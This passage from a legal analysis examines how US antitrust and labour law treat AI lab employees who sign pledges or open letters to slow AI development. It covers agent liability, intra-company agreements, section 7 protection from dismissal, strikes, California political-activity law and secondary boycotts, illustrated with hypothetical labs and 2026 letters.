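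Hydrolevel demanded a correction. The society wrote in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, the society investigated and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the original letter. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold everything except the lawsuit, and received only salvage value. The other defendants settled, leaving the society as the only defendant.

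The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because Hardin had answered with the society's reputation behind him. The majority reasoned that if liability depended on approval, organisations would have a reason to avoid learning what their agents did. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two others, wrote that he knew of no earlier antitrust decision imposing treble damages on this basis alone. The majority left the limits of the rule open and noted that the case did not involve a good-faith reading of a code with reasonable support in health or safety.

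An AI company lends its reputation in a similar way when it makes someone its chief scientist and lets her speak for it in public. If she tells Birch that Alder will hold back its next model, Birch may reasonably believe her, and Alder may be liable even if its board knew nothing. A disclaimer can prevent that belief. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote next to her signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that she signed in a personal capacity. But a disclaimer would not help someone who later made decisions for the company under an agreement with a rival.

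Hydrolevel also gives employers a reason to watch what their staff sign, since the Court wanted organisations to police their agents. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise it to stop senior staff from joining a pledge, or to disown the pledge quickly.

Groups that organise pledges could also be liable for what their volunteers do, because the Court saw no reason to exempt nonprofits. A workers' organisation in a labour dispute is safer, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act's requirement of clear proof protects organisations as well as their members.

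### Agreements inside one company

Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate parties, and people who work for the same company usually count as one party. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984). After Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a former Regal officer set up a competitor. Copperweld sent his equipment supplier a warning letter, and the supplier cancelled his order. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, and the trebled damages came to about $7.5 million.

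The Court reversed the judgment because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have a single interest. It started from the rule that officers and employees of one firm cannot conspire with each other under section 1 when they carry out the firm's policies, because their agreement does not combine economic power that had been used for different goals.

This rule should protect campaigns inside one company regardless of the signers' rank. More than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, signed the April 2026 letter against classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. If Google had agreed, it would have been one company deciding which contracts to take. The protection ends when employees of a rival company join the agreement.

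Some appeals courts make an exception for people with an independent personal stake, treating them as capable of conspiring with their own company. In Greenville Publishing v. Daily Reflector (1974), a newspaper's president allegedly had a financial interest in other businesses that competed with the plaintiff. The court held that he might therefore have conspired with the newspaper. Courts read the exception narrowly because almost every officer gains when the company does well.

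Shares in a rival might be enough to make an employee and his employer separate parties, but shares in the employer generally would not be, because they give the holder the same interest as the company. AI researchers often change labs, and some may keep shares in a former employer. If an Alder executive with a large holding in Birch arranged for Alder to delay a model, a plaintiff could argue that he and Alder were separate parties, even if nobody at Birch knew about the arrangement.

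### Agreements through a go-between

Companies can also reach an agreement through someone who deals with each of them separately. In Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), the retailer wanted toy manufacturers to stop supplying warehouse clubs with the same toys it sold. The manufacturers were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did the same, so the retailer passed assurances between them. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with one another.

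Dealing with the same go-between does not prove such an agreement. In re Musical Instruments (2015) was a suit by buyers who alleged that guitar makers had conspired through Guitar Center, a large retailer that had pressed each of them to set minimum advertised prices. The appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal because each maker could have had its own reasons for giving in to an important customer.

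An outside group that collects signatures from Alder and Birch staff therefore connects the signers, but not necessarily their employers. The companies' risk rises sharply if executives use the group to pass messages to each other. If the group's director tells Birch's chief executive that Alder will delay its model provided Birch does too, and then tells Alder that Birch accepts, the two labs have probably made an agreement, even though they never spoke directly.

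### Four people who might sign

Suppose four people sign a pledge not to work on a certain kind of training run until their labs adopt new safeguards.

A court would almost certainly see a junior engineer as a worker. She controls only her own labour, and nobody at a rival lab could reasonably think she had promised anything on Alder's behalf. That could change if her manager told her to sign, because the pledge would start to look like the company's project.

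A team lead who sets training schedules would probably count as a worker too, as long as she withholds only her own work. But if she tells her counterpart at Birch that Alder's next run will start in June instead of March, and then changes the schedule, she is doing her job, and a court would treat her actions as Alder's. Whether she is a supervisor under labour law is a separate question that affects her protection from dismissal. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, mentioned his role in his comment on the July statement, but he wrote only that it seemed prudent to have the ability to slow down, which does not commit Anthropic to a schedule.

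A court would be more likely to treat a chief scientist's agreement as her company's, because she helps decide what the company builds. Her best counterargument comes from American Federation of Musicians v. Carroll (1968). Orchestra leaders who hired musicians for weddings and similar events often played in the band themselves. The Supreme Court treated them as part of the labour group, even though they were employers, because they competed with union members for work. A chief scientist who still does research might make a similar claim, but it would be hard to defend if she could also cancel a training run.

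A person's job title can greatly change how their comment is understood. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wished in a comment on the July statement that labs would design pacing mechanisms voluntarily. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote in another comment that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs see that all the others also want to slow down. Klingner's comment is arguably closer to a call for a joint slowdown, but a court would read it as one worker's opinion. Rivals could more easily take Schulman's comment for his company's position, especially since ABC7 noted that he had helped found OpenAI and later started Thinking Machines.

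Even so, Schulman's comment is weak evidence of an unlawful proposal. He wanted labs to design tools for slowing down, which is different from agreeing to use them, and he named no limit, date or condition. The comment would matter more if Thinking Machines later agreed on a pace with its rivals and a plaintiff wanted to show where the idea started.

A founder with a large shareholding would almost always count as acting for the company. If he controls it, he has no employer to bargain with, and his fortune depends on its success. Anthropic left no doubt that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was acting for the company when its official statement supporting the July petition mentioned that he, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. If he signed a pledge to stop work, rivals could take his signature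 as Anthropic's promise.

### The We Will Not Be Divided letter

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models without restriction. Anthropic refused to allow lethal strikes without human involvement or surveillance of US citizens. Defense officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut off its sales to military suppliers, or to force its cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

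Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter to the leaders of both companies, which were themselves negotiating with the Pentagon. The letter urged the leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The signatories accused the government of using each company's fear that the other would give in to divide them. They wrote that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios), and that they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

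By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and later came close to 1,000. About half of the first 450 were anonymous, but the organisers had verified that all were current employees. The organisers did not work for either company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

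On the Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic. He also said that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same limits and that he hoped for a solution that would suit other AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. OpenAI soon reached a deal, reportedly without the constraints that Anthropic had wanted, and by April Google was reportedly close to a deal that also lacked them. The companies never took the joint stand that the letter had asked for. The government did label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal.

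### Appeal, invitation or boycott

If Google and OpenAI had agreed to refuse the Pentagon's terms, they would have been in serious antitrust trouble. The closest precedent is FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986). Dental insurers wanted X-rays with patients' claims so that they could check whether treatment was necessary. Fewer than 100 dentists formed a group, called it a union in the hope of avoiding antitrust law, and agreed not to send the X-rays. They argued that insurers who relied on X-rays might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them under the rule of reason, because they were competitors who had agreed to deny customers a service they wanted.

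The Pentagon was also a customer asking for terms its suppliers disliked. The signatories said it was dividing the companies, which in antitrust terms is a buyer using competition between sellers. If each seller knows the other will hold out, the buyer loses that advantage. The federal government could also have sued for treble damages, which the law allows when an antitrust violation injures it as a buyer.

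But the employees did not make that agreement, and because they lacked authority to act for their companies, it is hard to treat the letter as an invitation to collude under section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC usually brings such cases when one competitor approaches another. In 2010, for example, it settled with the truck rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had allegedly told managers to tell a rival that U-Haul was raising its rates and that the rival should do the same. A letter from Google's chief executive asking OpenAI to stand together against the Pentagon would be a similar approach, but a letter from Google engineers, half of them anonymous, is not an offer from Google, and the engineers could not have carried one out.

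The signatories' best reply is that they asked each company to keep a policy it could lawfully choose alone. They urged the leaders to "continue" to refuse, which suggests that both were already refusing. They could say that "stand together" was a call for solidarity in a political dispute, and that "none of us" meant the employees, whose opinions are not their companies' negotiating plans. They set no price and did not threaten to stop work. Speech about how the government uses AI for surveillance and war also has strong constitutional protection.

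A court would probably accept most of this and treat the letter as a lawful appeal. The letter's weakest point is its request for the two leaders to act together, because the companies could not safely agree to that. The organisers could have reduced the risk by asking each company to refuse regardless of what the other did.

Other people in the same dispute made legally safer appeals. Unions and worker groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged "our own companies" to refuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The Decoder also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to their own chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, technology founders, engineers and investors objected to punishing a company for declining a change to its contract. Petitioning immunity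 would cover that appeal to the government.

### The evidence that would decide the matter

To find out whether the companies themselves had agreed, a plaintiff's lawyers would look for records of how the employees' campaign began and how managers responded.

| Question | Evidence of workers acting for themselves | Evidence of companies acting through them |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text? | Employees or outside volunteers | Executives or company lawyers |
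| On whose time? | Evenings, with personal accounts | Paid hours, with help from the company's press office |
| With whose approval? | Nobody's, or managers objected | Managers cleared the text or encouraged staff to sign |
| What did management do next? | Ignored the request or decided alone | Told a rival that it would comply if the rival did too |

By these measures, the July petition would look partly like a company project. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed its aims. Petitioning immunity removes most of the legal risk here, but the same involvement in a pledge to stop training would be much riskier. Even a sincere pledge might raise suspicion if management welcomed it, since a lab that wanted to slow down but feared antitrust law could use its staff to disguise an agreement with its rivals.

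The known evidence about the February letter favours the employees. Outsiders organised the letter, and OpenAI negotiated its own contract within days instead of holding out with its rivals. Altman's memo to his staff shows only what OpenAI meant to do. A message from him to Google's chief executive, offering to refuse the Pentagon's terms if Google did too, would be far more damaging.

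## Whether US labour law protects participants from dismissal

An engineer who signs a pledge on her own behalf does not commit Alder to anything, but Alder can still fire her for it unless section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act or another statute forbids the dismissal. Section 7 protects her only if she is an employee under the Act, she and her colleagues are pursuing their interests as employees, and they avoid tactics that forfeit protection. In campaigns about AI risk, the second condition is the hardest to show.

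### Research leads, supervisors and managers

The National Labor Relations Act expressly covers professionals, so high pay and a doctorate do not disqualify anyone. It excludes independent contractors, so a freelancer may be able to use the labour exemption in an antitrust suit and still have no remedy if the company ends her contract because she organised.

Supervisors are also outside the Act. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers, including hiring, promoting, disciplining, assigning and responsibly directing other employees. Anyone who holds even one of them is a supervisor if exercising it for the employer requires independent judgment. In Oakwood Healthcare (2006), the Labor Board added that directing colleagues counts only if the employer holds the person accountable for their work. A lead at Alder who decides which engineer runs which experiment, and whose own review suffers if the engineers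 do poor work, is probably a supervisor. A senior researcher who has none of these powers is not a supervisor, even if everyone follows her advice.

Alder may dismiss a supervisor for joining her staff's protest, but not for refusing to punish her staff illegally. If the case reaches the Board, Alder has to prove that she is a supervisor, and her job title does not determine whether she is one.

Courts created the exclusion of managers. NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974) concerned employees who bought parts for a factory. The Supreme Court held that the Act excludes everyone who makes and carries out company policy, even if they have no role in personnel matters. In NLRB v. Yeshiva University (1980), the Court voted five to four to apply this rule to the university's professors because they effectively decided what it taught, whom it admitted and who graduated. The Court noted that professionals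 who only make decisions within their own projects, such as engineers who lead project teams, are not managers.

A researcher who chooses the data for a training run is therefore probably still an employee under the Act. A researcher who sits on the committee that decides whether Alder releases a model looks more like a Yeshiva professor, as does a safety lead who writes the company's rules on when to halt training. A lab that gives its researchers a real vote on such questions may unintentionally remove their protection.

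### SpaceX and the staff of its AI business

Staff of SpaceX's AI business face another obstacle, because the Labor Board has given up jurisdiction over the company. In 2022 SpaceX fired eight engineers who had helped write or circulate an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. The engineers filed charges that November, and the Board issued a complaint in January 2024. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing among other things that the Constitution does not allow the Board's members such strong protection from removal by the president. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld orders halting the Board's case, according to Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*.

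SpaceX also argued that it falls under the Railway Labor Act, the separate statute for railways and airlines. The National Mediation Board, which handles disputes under that statute, agreed in January 2026. It reasoned in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026) that rockets pass through the same airspace as aircraft, that SpaceX offers its launches to the public, and that it carries letters to astronauts under government contracts. On 9 February, the Labor Board dismissed the engineers' case and signalled that it would stay out of future cases against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

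SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, that same month (The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*), so the January opinion did not consider the people who build xAI's Grok models. The opinion covers SpaceX "and its employees involved in space transportation operations". In a footnote, the National Mediation Board discussed a 1963 ruling that the Railway Labor Act did not cover an airline's staff who maintained a nuclear research site. The Board did not apply that ruling because nobody had argued that the eight engineers' work was unrelated to launches.

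A Grok researcher could make that argument, but no agency or court appears to have ruled on it. If she loses, the Railway Labor Act still protects her for organising a union, but Proskauer notes that the National Labor Relations Act is generally seen as more protective of joint protest. The decision does not affect staff at the other large AI labs, because those labs do not carry passengers or mail.

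### How close to working life the purpose has to be

A purely personal complaint does not count as concerted activity. In May 2026 the Labor Board ruled that Apple could lawfully fire a developer who had sent colleagues mass emails about her own quarrels with management (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges*, 2026).

Employees may act together with people at other companies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). A Texas paper company had barred employees from handing out a union newsletter in non-working areas of its plant because it objected to two items. One urged readers to write to their legislators to oppose adding a law to the state constitution that weakened unions. The other criticised the president for vetoing a rise in the minimum wage, although the company's staff already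 earned more than the proposed minimum.

The Court ruled for the employees by seven votes to two. It noted that the Act's definition of an employee is not limited to one employer's staff, and it held that section 7 covers employees' appeals to legislators to protect their interests as employees. Calling an issue political does not remove the protection. A letter from Alder's staff protesting against the dismissal of researchers at Birch would probably be protected, since defending other workers' jobs is close to the centre of what the Act protects.

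But the Court also accepted that some activity is too loosely connected to employees' interests to be protected, and it left the Board to decide where the limit lies case by case. In a footnote, it suggested that economic pressure may be unprotected when the employer has no control over the matter in dispute. A strike against Alder to make Congress pass a licensing law would therefore be much riskier than a letter to Congress about the same law.

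The Fifth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Motorola, Inc* (1993) shows how campaigning through an outside organisation can weaken employees' legal protection. Employees of Texas Instruments in Austin had founded a group against drug testing at work, and by early 1991 about half of its roughly 100 members worked at Motorola. The group campaigned for a city ordinance against random testing. Motorola was about to start such testing and refused to let members distribute the group's literature at its plant. The court upheld the refusal because the members were promoting an outside political organisation, even though testing plainly affected their jobs. It also found that Motorola had broken the law by threatening a software engineer's career over his opposition to testing. Researchers who campaign through an outside AI safety group are similarly exposed, and would be safer writing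 in their own name about conditions at their own companies.

The Labor Board's lawyers took a strict view of the link in July 2026. In October 2024, two Microsoft employees organised a walkout and vigil, with speeches and fundraising, at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, to protest against its sale of cloud computing to the Israeli government. Security staff told them to move the protest to public land nearby, but they went ahead anyway and Microsoft fired them. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), a memo to the Board's Seattle office, concluded that section 7 did not protect the protest.

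An earlier petition by the same campaign had demanded, among other things, that Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees be safe and free to speak at work. The protest invitation linked to this petition only through a toolkit, and the lawyers thought the connection far too indirect. They also rejected the argument that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and through it the company's profits and employees' pay. In their view, efforts to influence a product or the general direction of a business fall outside section 7 even if they have some financial effect on employees.

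Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, points out that the memo does not bind the Board. It still has considerable practical force because it comes from the general counsel's office, and an employee whose charge the general counsel rejects cannot take it to court. In McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, one of the firm's lawyers says that a Board under another administration could reach a different conclusion.

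A political protest can qualify if the participants are defending themselves as workers. In 2017 the same office found that section 7 protected Mexican-American employees who missed work to join a national "Day Without Immigrants", according to Jackson Lewis.

### AI risk as a working condition or a product decision

Whether AI risk counts as a working condition is disputed here for much the same reasons as under the labour exemption. Researchers would argue that it does, because it concerns the work their managers assign them and the chance that a model will take over that work. Companies would answer that the size and speed of a model are product decisions, and that researchers would face any danger to humanity even if they resigned.

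The Board has rejected claims by employees who acted only for the people they served. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), two nurses phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that section 7 did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about the residents. They would probably have won if they had complained that the heat made their own shifts unbearable.

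The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached a similar result in Ampersand Publishing v. NLRB (2012). Journalists at a newspaper in Santa Barbara had campaigned against the owner's interference in news coverage. The court held that a dispute over editorial control was unprotected and that adding a demand about wages did not change this. An employer that loses before the Board may always appeal to this court, so the decision matters to labs wherever they are located.

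Current Board precedent protects more joint action. Under Home Depot (2024), joint action is protected if better working conditions are one of its aims, even if other aims matter more. An appeals court refused to enforce that decision in 2025 on other grounds, and the general counsel intends to ask the Board to overturn it.

A person fired for signing *Pacing the Frontier* would have a weak claim under section 7, because the text they signed does not mention jobs, duties or pay. The signers could have improved their position by also asking for job guarantees for researchers whose work a model takes over, if they meant it. Employees who petitioned Meta not to use records of their computer use as training data would have a much stronger claim, since the petition concerns how the company treats its own staff. Bansal reports that Meta later let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes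 at a time. She also quotes a researcher who says that technology workers turned to demands about their own treatment from about 2019, after companies had ignored or punished protests over outside issues.

### Criticising the company's product in public

Employees with a good purpose can still lose protection if they publicly attack what their employer sells. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called Jefferson Standard after the broadcaster involved. Its technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina, wanted an arbitrator to review dismissals, and they picketed for weeks without trouble. Some of them then distributed 5,000 handbills in which they asked whether Charlotte was a second-class city and complained that the new television service showed only filmed programmes and no local sport. The handbills did not mention the labour dispute.

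The company fired ten technicians. The Board ordered it to reinstate one who had not been involved, and the Court held that the company had cause to fire the other nine. The Court objected that they had written as experts on behalf of the public and had not connected their criticism to any labour practice. Nobody found that they had deliberately misstated the facts.

Many open letters about AI safety criticise a company's product without mentioning a labour dispute. If researchers publicly warned that their employer's current model was unsafe and did not mention their own working conditions, the employer could probably fire them even if every word was true. Mentioning a labour dispute helps, but does not always protect them. In MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB (2017), sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that ill staff might have made the customers' food, and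 a federal appeals court held that the employer could fire them. Letters about the whole industry carry less of this risk because they do not disparage one employer's product. Whistleblower statutes may protect someone who reports the same facts to a regulator.

Employees can also lose protection by disclosing secrets. In March 2026 the general counsel's lawyers advised that an employee had lost protection by posting a password-protected link to a confidential internal meeting (Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*).

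Employees have more room for criticism inside the company, though less than before. On 23 September 2026 the NLRB abandoned tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). Two months earlier, one of its judges had found that the software company Atlassian broke the law by firing an engineer who clashed with its leadership on Slack (Human Resources Director, *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership*, 2026).

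### Strikes, slowdowns and refusing one project

Section 7 also protects strikes, even when the strikers have no union. The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962) arose from a walkout in Baltimore on 5 January 1959. The temperature fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit that day, and the furnace that heated the company's machine shop had broken down overnight. Seven of the eight machinists on the day shift went home, and the company's president fired them the same morning.

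The Court ruled that the company had to take the workers back. They were protected even though they had broken a rule against leaving without permission and had made no specific demand. The company pointed out that it was already repairing the furnace, but the Court answered that workers' decision to stop work does not have to be reasonable, as long as the dispute is about their conditions. Researchers who struck over their own conditions would therefore not have to show that their fears about AI were well founded.

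The protection covers people who stop work completely, but generally not those who stay, draw full pay and choose which tasks to do. The table assumes that the researchers' purpose qualifies and that no contract forbids them to strike.

| What Alder's researchers do | May Alder fire them for it? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all work until Alder meets a demand | No, but it may replace them permanently | Mackay Radio (1938) |
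| Refuse one project and do the rest of their job | Usually yes | Montgomery Ward (1946) |
| Deliberately work slowly | Yes | Elk Lumber (1950) |
| Strike for a day every few weeks under one plan | Probably yes | Walmart (2019) |
| Occupy the office and refuse to leave | Usually yes | Fansteel (1939) |

In Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company's Kansas City staff kept doing their other work but refused to process orders from its Chicago branch, where workers were on strike. A federal appeals court held that employees may strike but may not stay at work on terms they set for themselves. The Board similarly objects to repeated short strikes, because they let workers disrupt a business while losing little pay and give the employer no good opportunity to replace them. A single short stoppage usually remains protected.

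This rule is a problem for the 300 researchers who pledged not to take part in training runs without human review. Their offer to continue all their other work makes the pledge look moderate and probably helps in an antitrust case, but it also makes them easier to fire, because Alder can treat each refusal as insubordination. They would have a much better claim to protection if they stopped all work until Alder agreed to the same safeguards. They could also ask for other assignments and, if Alder said no, decide whether to strike.

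Federal safety rules make an exception for immediate physical danger. In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that lets employees refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get an inspection. The workers in that case had refused to walk on a wire screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Refusing to work on a training run because it might contribute to a disaster years later would almost certainly not qualify.

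Permanent replacement means that an employer may give a striker's job to someone else and keep that person after the strike. In NLRB v. Mackay Radio (1938), a telegraph company brought in operators from other cities to break a strike in San Francisco, and five of them wanted to stay. The Supreme Court held that the company could keep them, but could not single out the union's most active members when choosing which strikers to leave without a job. Replaced strikers are still legally employees. If they offer to return without conditions, the company must recall them as suitable jobs open up, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere.

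Strikers have stronger rights if they stop work over an employer's violation of labour law, such as the illegal dismissal of an organiser. The employer then has to take them back, even if that means dismissing their replacements. Frontier researchers are also harder to replace than telegraph operators, at least while few people have their skills. But Alder need not pay them while they are on strike, and their shares may stop vesting.

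### What happened to dismissed technology workers

Technology companies have dismissed staff several times since 2019 after protests over contracts, and neither the National Labor Relations Board nor a court appears to have ruled that such a protest was protected. In November 2019 Google fired four engineers who had organised colleagues and taken part in protests, including against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. The next month it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, after she created a pop-up message telling colleagues about their labour rights. Google said the five had broken its information security rules, according to the Insurance Journal (2020).

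They filed charges with help from the Communications Workers of America union. After investigating for a year, the Board issued a complaint over only two of the dismissals, those of Spiers and Laurence Berland. It also alleged that Google had illegally spied on workers (Fortune, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, NLRB says*, 2020). By 2021 the Board was also pursuing the claim that Google had fired people for protesting against the border agency contract. Berland settled privately that July (Fortune, 2021), and Google settled with six engineers in March 2022 on terms that remain secret (Roth, *Google settles with engineers who said they were fired*). As a result, nobody ruled on whether section 7 had protected the protests over the contract.

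The 2024 dismissals at Google were larger. On 16 April, employees held sit-ins at offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired over two dozen the next day, including some who had not taken part directly, according to a statement by the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. A charge filed on 29 April alleged that Google had fired or put on leave about 50 workers (Claims Journal's *Fired Google Workers Ousted Over Israeli Contract Protests File Complaint* (2024)).

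The protesters at Google had better evidence of a workplace purpose than the organisers at Microsoft. According to a lawsuit by one of the dismissed employees, excerpted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026), their demands included action against harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and against a mental health crisis that the contract had allegedly caused among staff. The employee alleges anti-Arab bias as well as retaliation, so she could sue without going through the Board. In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let part of her case proceed.

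The others could still lose their protection because of the sit-ins. In Fansteel, the Supreme Court let a company dismiss strikers who had seized two of its buildings and held them for days against court orders. The Google protesters stayed for about ten hours and describe their action as peaceful and non-disruptive, which may be enough to distinguish their case. The NLRB's docket page for *Google, LLC* (2024), a New York charge with the same filing date, still listed the case as open in May 2026.

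Amazon fired two technology workers who had publicly supported its warehouse staff. Lawyers for the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) directed the board's Seattle office to issue a complaint against the company. Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021).

### The Labor Board in 2026

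For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It formally regained a quorum in January 2026 (OnLabor). By September it had a larger Republican majority, which then began to overturn precedents that favoured workers and may overturn Home Depot next. Employers are still challenging the Board's structure in other courts. As of February, the appeals courts that cover California and New Jersey had let the Board's cases continue while those challenges proceed (Proskauer).

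A contested case usually takes years. The SpaceX engineers waited more than three years and never got a hearing on whether their letter was protected. In the Apple case, the Board took 16 months just to review a judge's decision, and the losing side can still take the case to a federal appeals court.

The remedy is modest by the standards of AI salaries. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable (Fortune, 2019). It also deducts from back pay what the employee has earned elsewhere since the dismissal, so a researcher who quickly finds an equally well-paid job receives little money. A charge may be useful mainly because it pressures the company to settle.

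### California's protection of political activity

California law partly fills this gap by protecting employees' political activity. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to have rules or policies that control employees' political activities, and section 1102 forbids them to threaten dismissal to influence employees' political action. In Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone (1979), the California Supreme Court interpreted political activity to include support for causes as well as candidates.

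These sections have no exclusion for supervisors or managers, and an employee can use them even if she acted alone. She can sue for damages in court without first persuading the Labor Board's general counsel to take up her case. In Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication (2003), a state appeals court allowed such a claim by an editor whose newspaper had fired him after he criticised a member of Congress on the radio in his own time.

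Suppose Alder, based in San Francisco, fires its head of research for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Section 7 would not protect her, because she is a supervisor and the statement is not about working conditions. She would have a fairly good claim under state law, since the statement calls for the US government to adopt a policy and she signed it in her own name. Alder might argue that it fired her for another reason, such as her using the company's name without permission, or that one dismissal does not amount to a rule or policy. An email warning staff not to sign political petitions would be strong evidence against both arguments.

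A letter asking Alder's chief executive to postpone a model is harder to call political, because it concerns a business decision and asks nothing of the government. The We Will Not Be Divided letter falls in between, as it was addressed to two companies but dealt with state surveillance and war. These sections probably would not protect a refusal to work, whatever its motive, because an employer may require people to do their jobs.

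Federal law limits what the states can do, because it generally leaves disputes over conduct that section 7 arguably protects to the Labor Board. In July 2026 a federal court permanently blocked a New York law that would have let a state agency take over some of the Board's work (Eron and Gruttadaurio, 2026, *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State's Effort to Replace the NLRB*). Alder could use the same principle against a Californian claim by arguing that the petition was really about working conditions. An employee's lawyer therefore has to decide early which argument to put first.

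New York also has a statute on off-duty political activity, but it defines such activity as running for office, campaigning for a candidate or raising political funds. A researcher in Alder's New York office who signed the same petition would probably have no claim under the statute.

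## When pressure on another company becomes a secondary boycott

The law protects strikes best when employees strike their own company over their own conditions, but a campaign to slow AI development rarely concerns only one company. Alder's staff may win a limit and then want to put pressure on Birch, which carries on without one, or on the companies that supply Birch's chips and computing power. Section 8(b)(4) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids much of this pressure when a union or a similar group organises it. Employees who join a boycott that violates the section also lose their protection from dismissal.

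### What section 8(b)(4) forbids

The section applies to labour organisations and their agents. They may not induce any company's employees to strike, or to refuse to handle goods or perform services, if one of their aims is to make a company stop doing business with another. They also may not threaten, coerce or restrain a company with the same aim. The ban protects neutrals, meaning companies not involved in the dispute.

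A union can violate Section 8(b)(4) even if only one of its aims is unlawful, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in Electrical Workers v. NLRB (1951). According to the NLRB's public guide *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))*, a union can also violate the section if it wants two companies to do only somewhat less business with each other.

The rule about employees is stricter than the rule about companies, because a union can break it with mere encouragement. In the guide's example, a union may ask a manager at a neutral company to stop buying from the company it is in dispute with, but it may not ask him to stop working. A labour organisation could therefore write to the head of a cloud company and ask her to drop Birch as a customer, but it would break the law if it asked her technicians, even politely, to refuse to service Birch's machines.

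Free speech has not been a successful defence. In the 1951 case, a union agent peacefully picketed a building site to get the carpenters to walk out and the main contractor to drop an electrical firm. The Court held that the Act's clause protecting the expression of opinions did not cover him. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a First Amendment challenge by an ironworkers' union, as two other appeals courts had before it (Labor Relations Update's *No, Unions Do Not Have a Free Speech Right to Engage in* (2019)).

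A company that complains of a secondary boycott gets much faster help than an employee who complains of a dismissal. Section 10(l) of the *National Labor Relations Act* requires the NLRB's regional staff to investigate secondary boycott charges before almost all others. If they have reasonable cause to believe the charge, they must ask a federal court for an injunction, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act's limits on labour injunctions do not apply. A court could therefore stop a boycott long before the NLRB decided whether it was illegal.

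Companies can also sue under section 303 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947. They can recover their actual losses but not triple damages, and they can collect only from the organisation, not its members.

### When a group of employees becomes a labour organisation

Section 2(5) defines a labour organisation as an organisation "of any kind" in which employees participate and which exists at least partly to deal with employers about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. A group can meet this definition without a charter, dues or recognition by an employer. In NLRB v. Cabot Carbon (1959), the Supreme Court applied it to employee committees that raised working conditions with managers but did not formally bargain.

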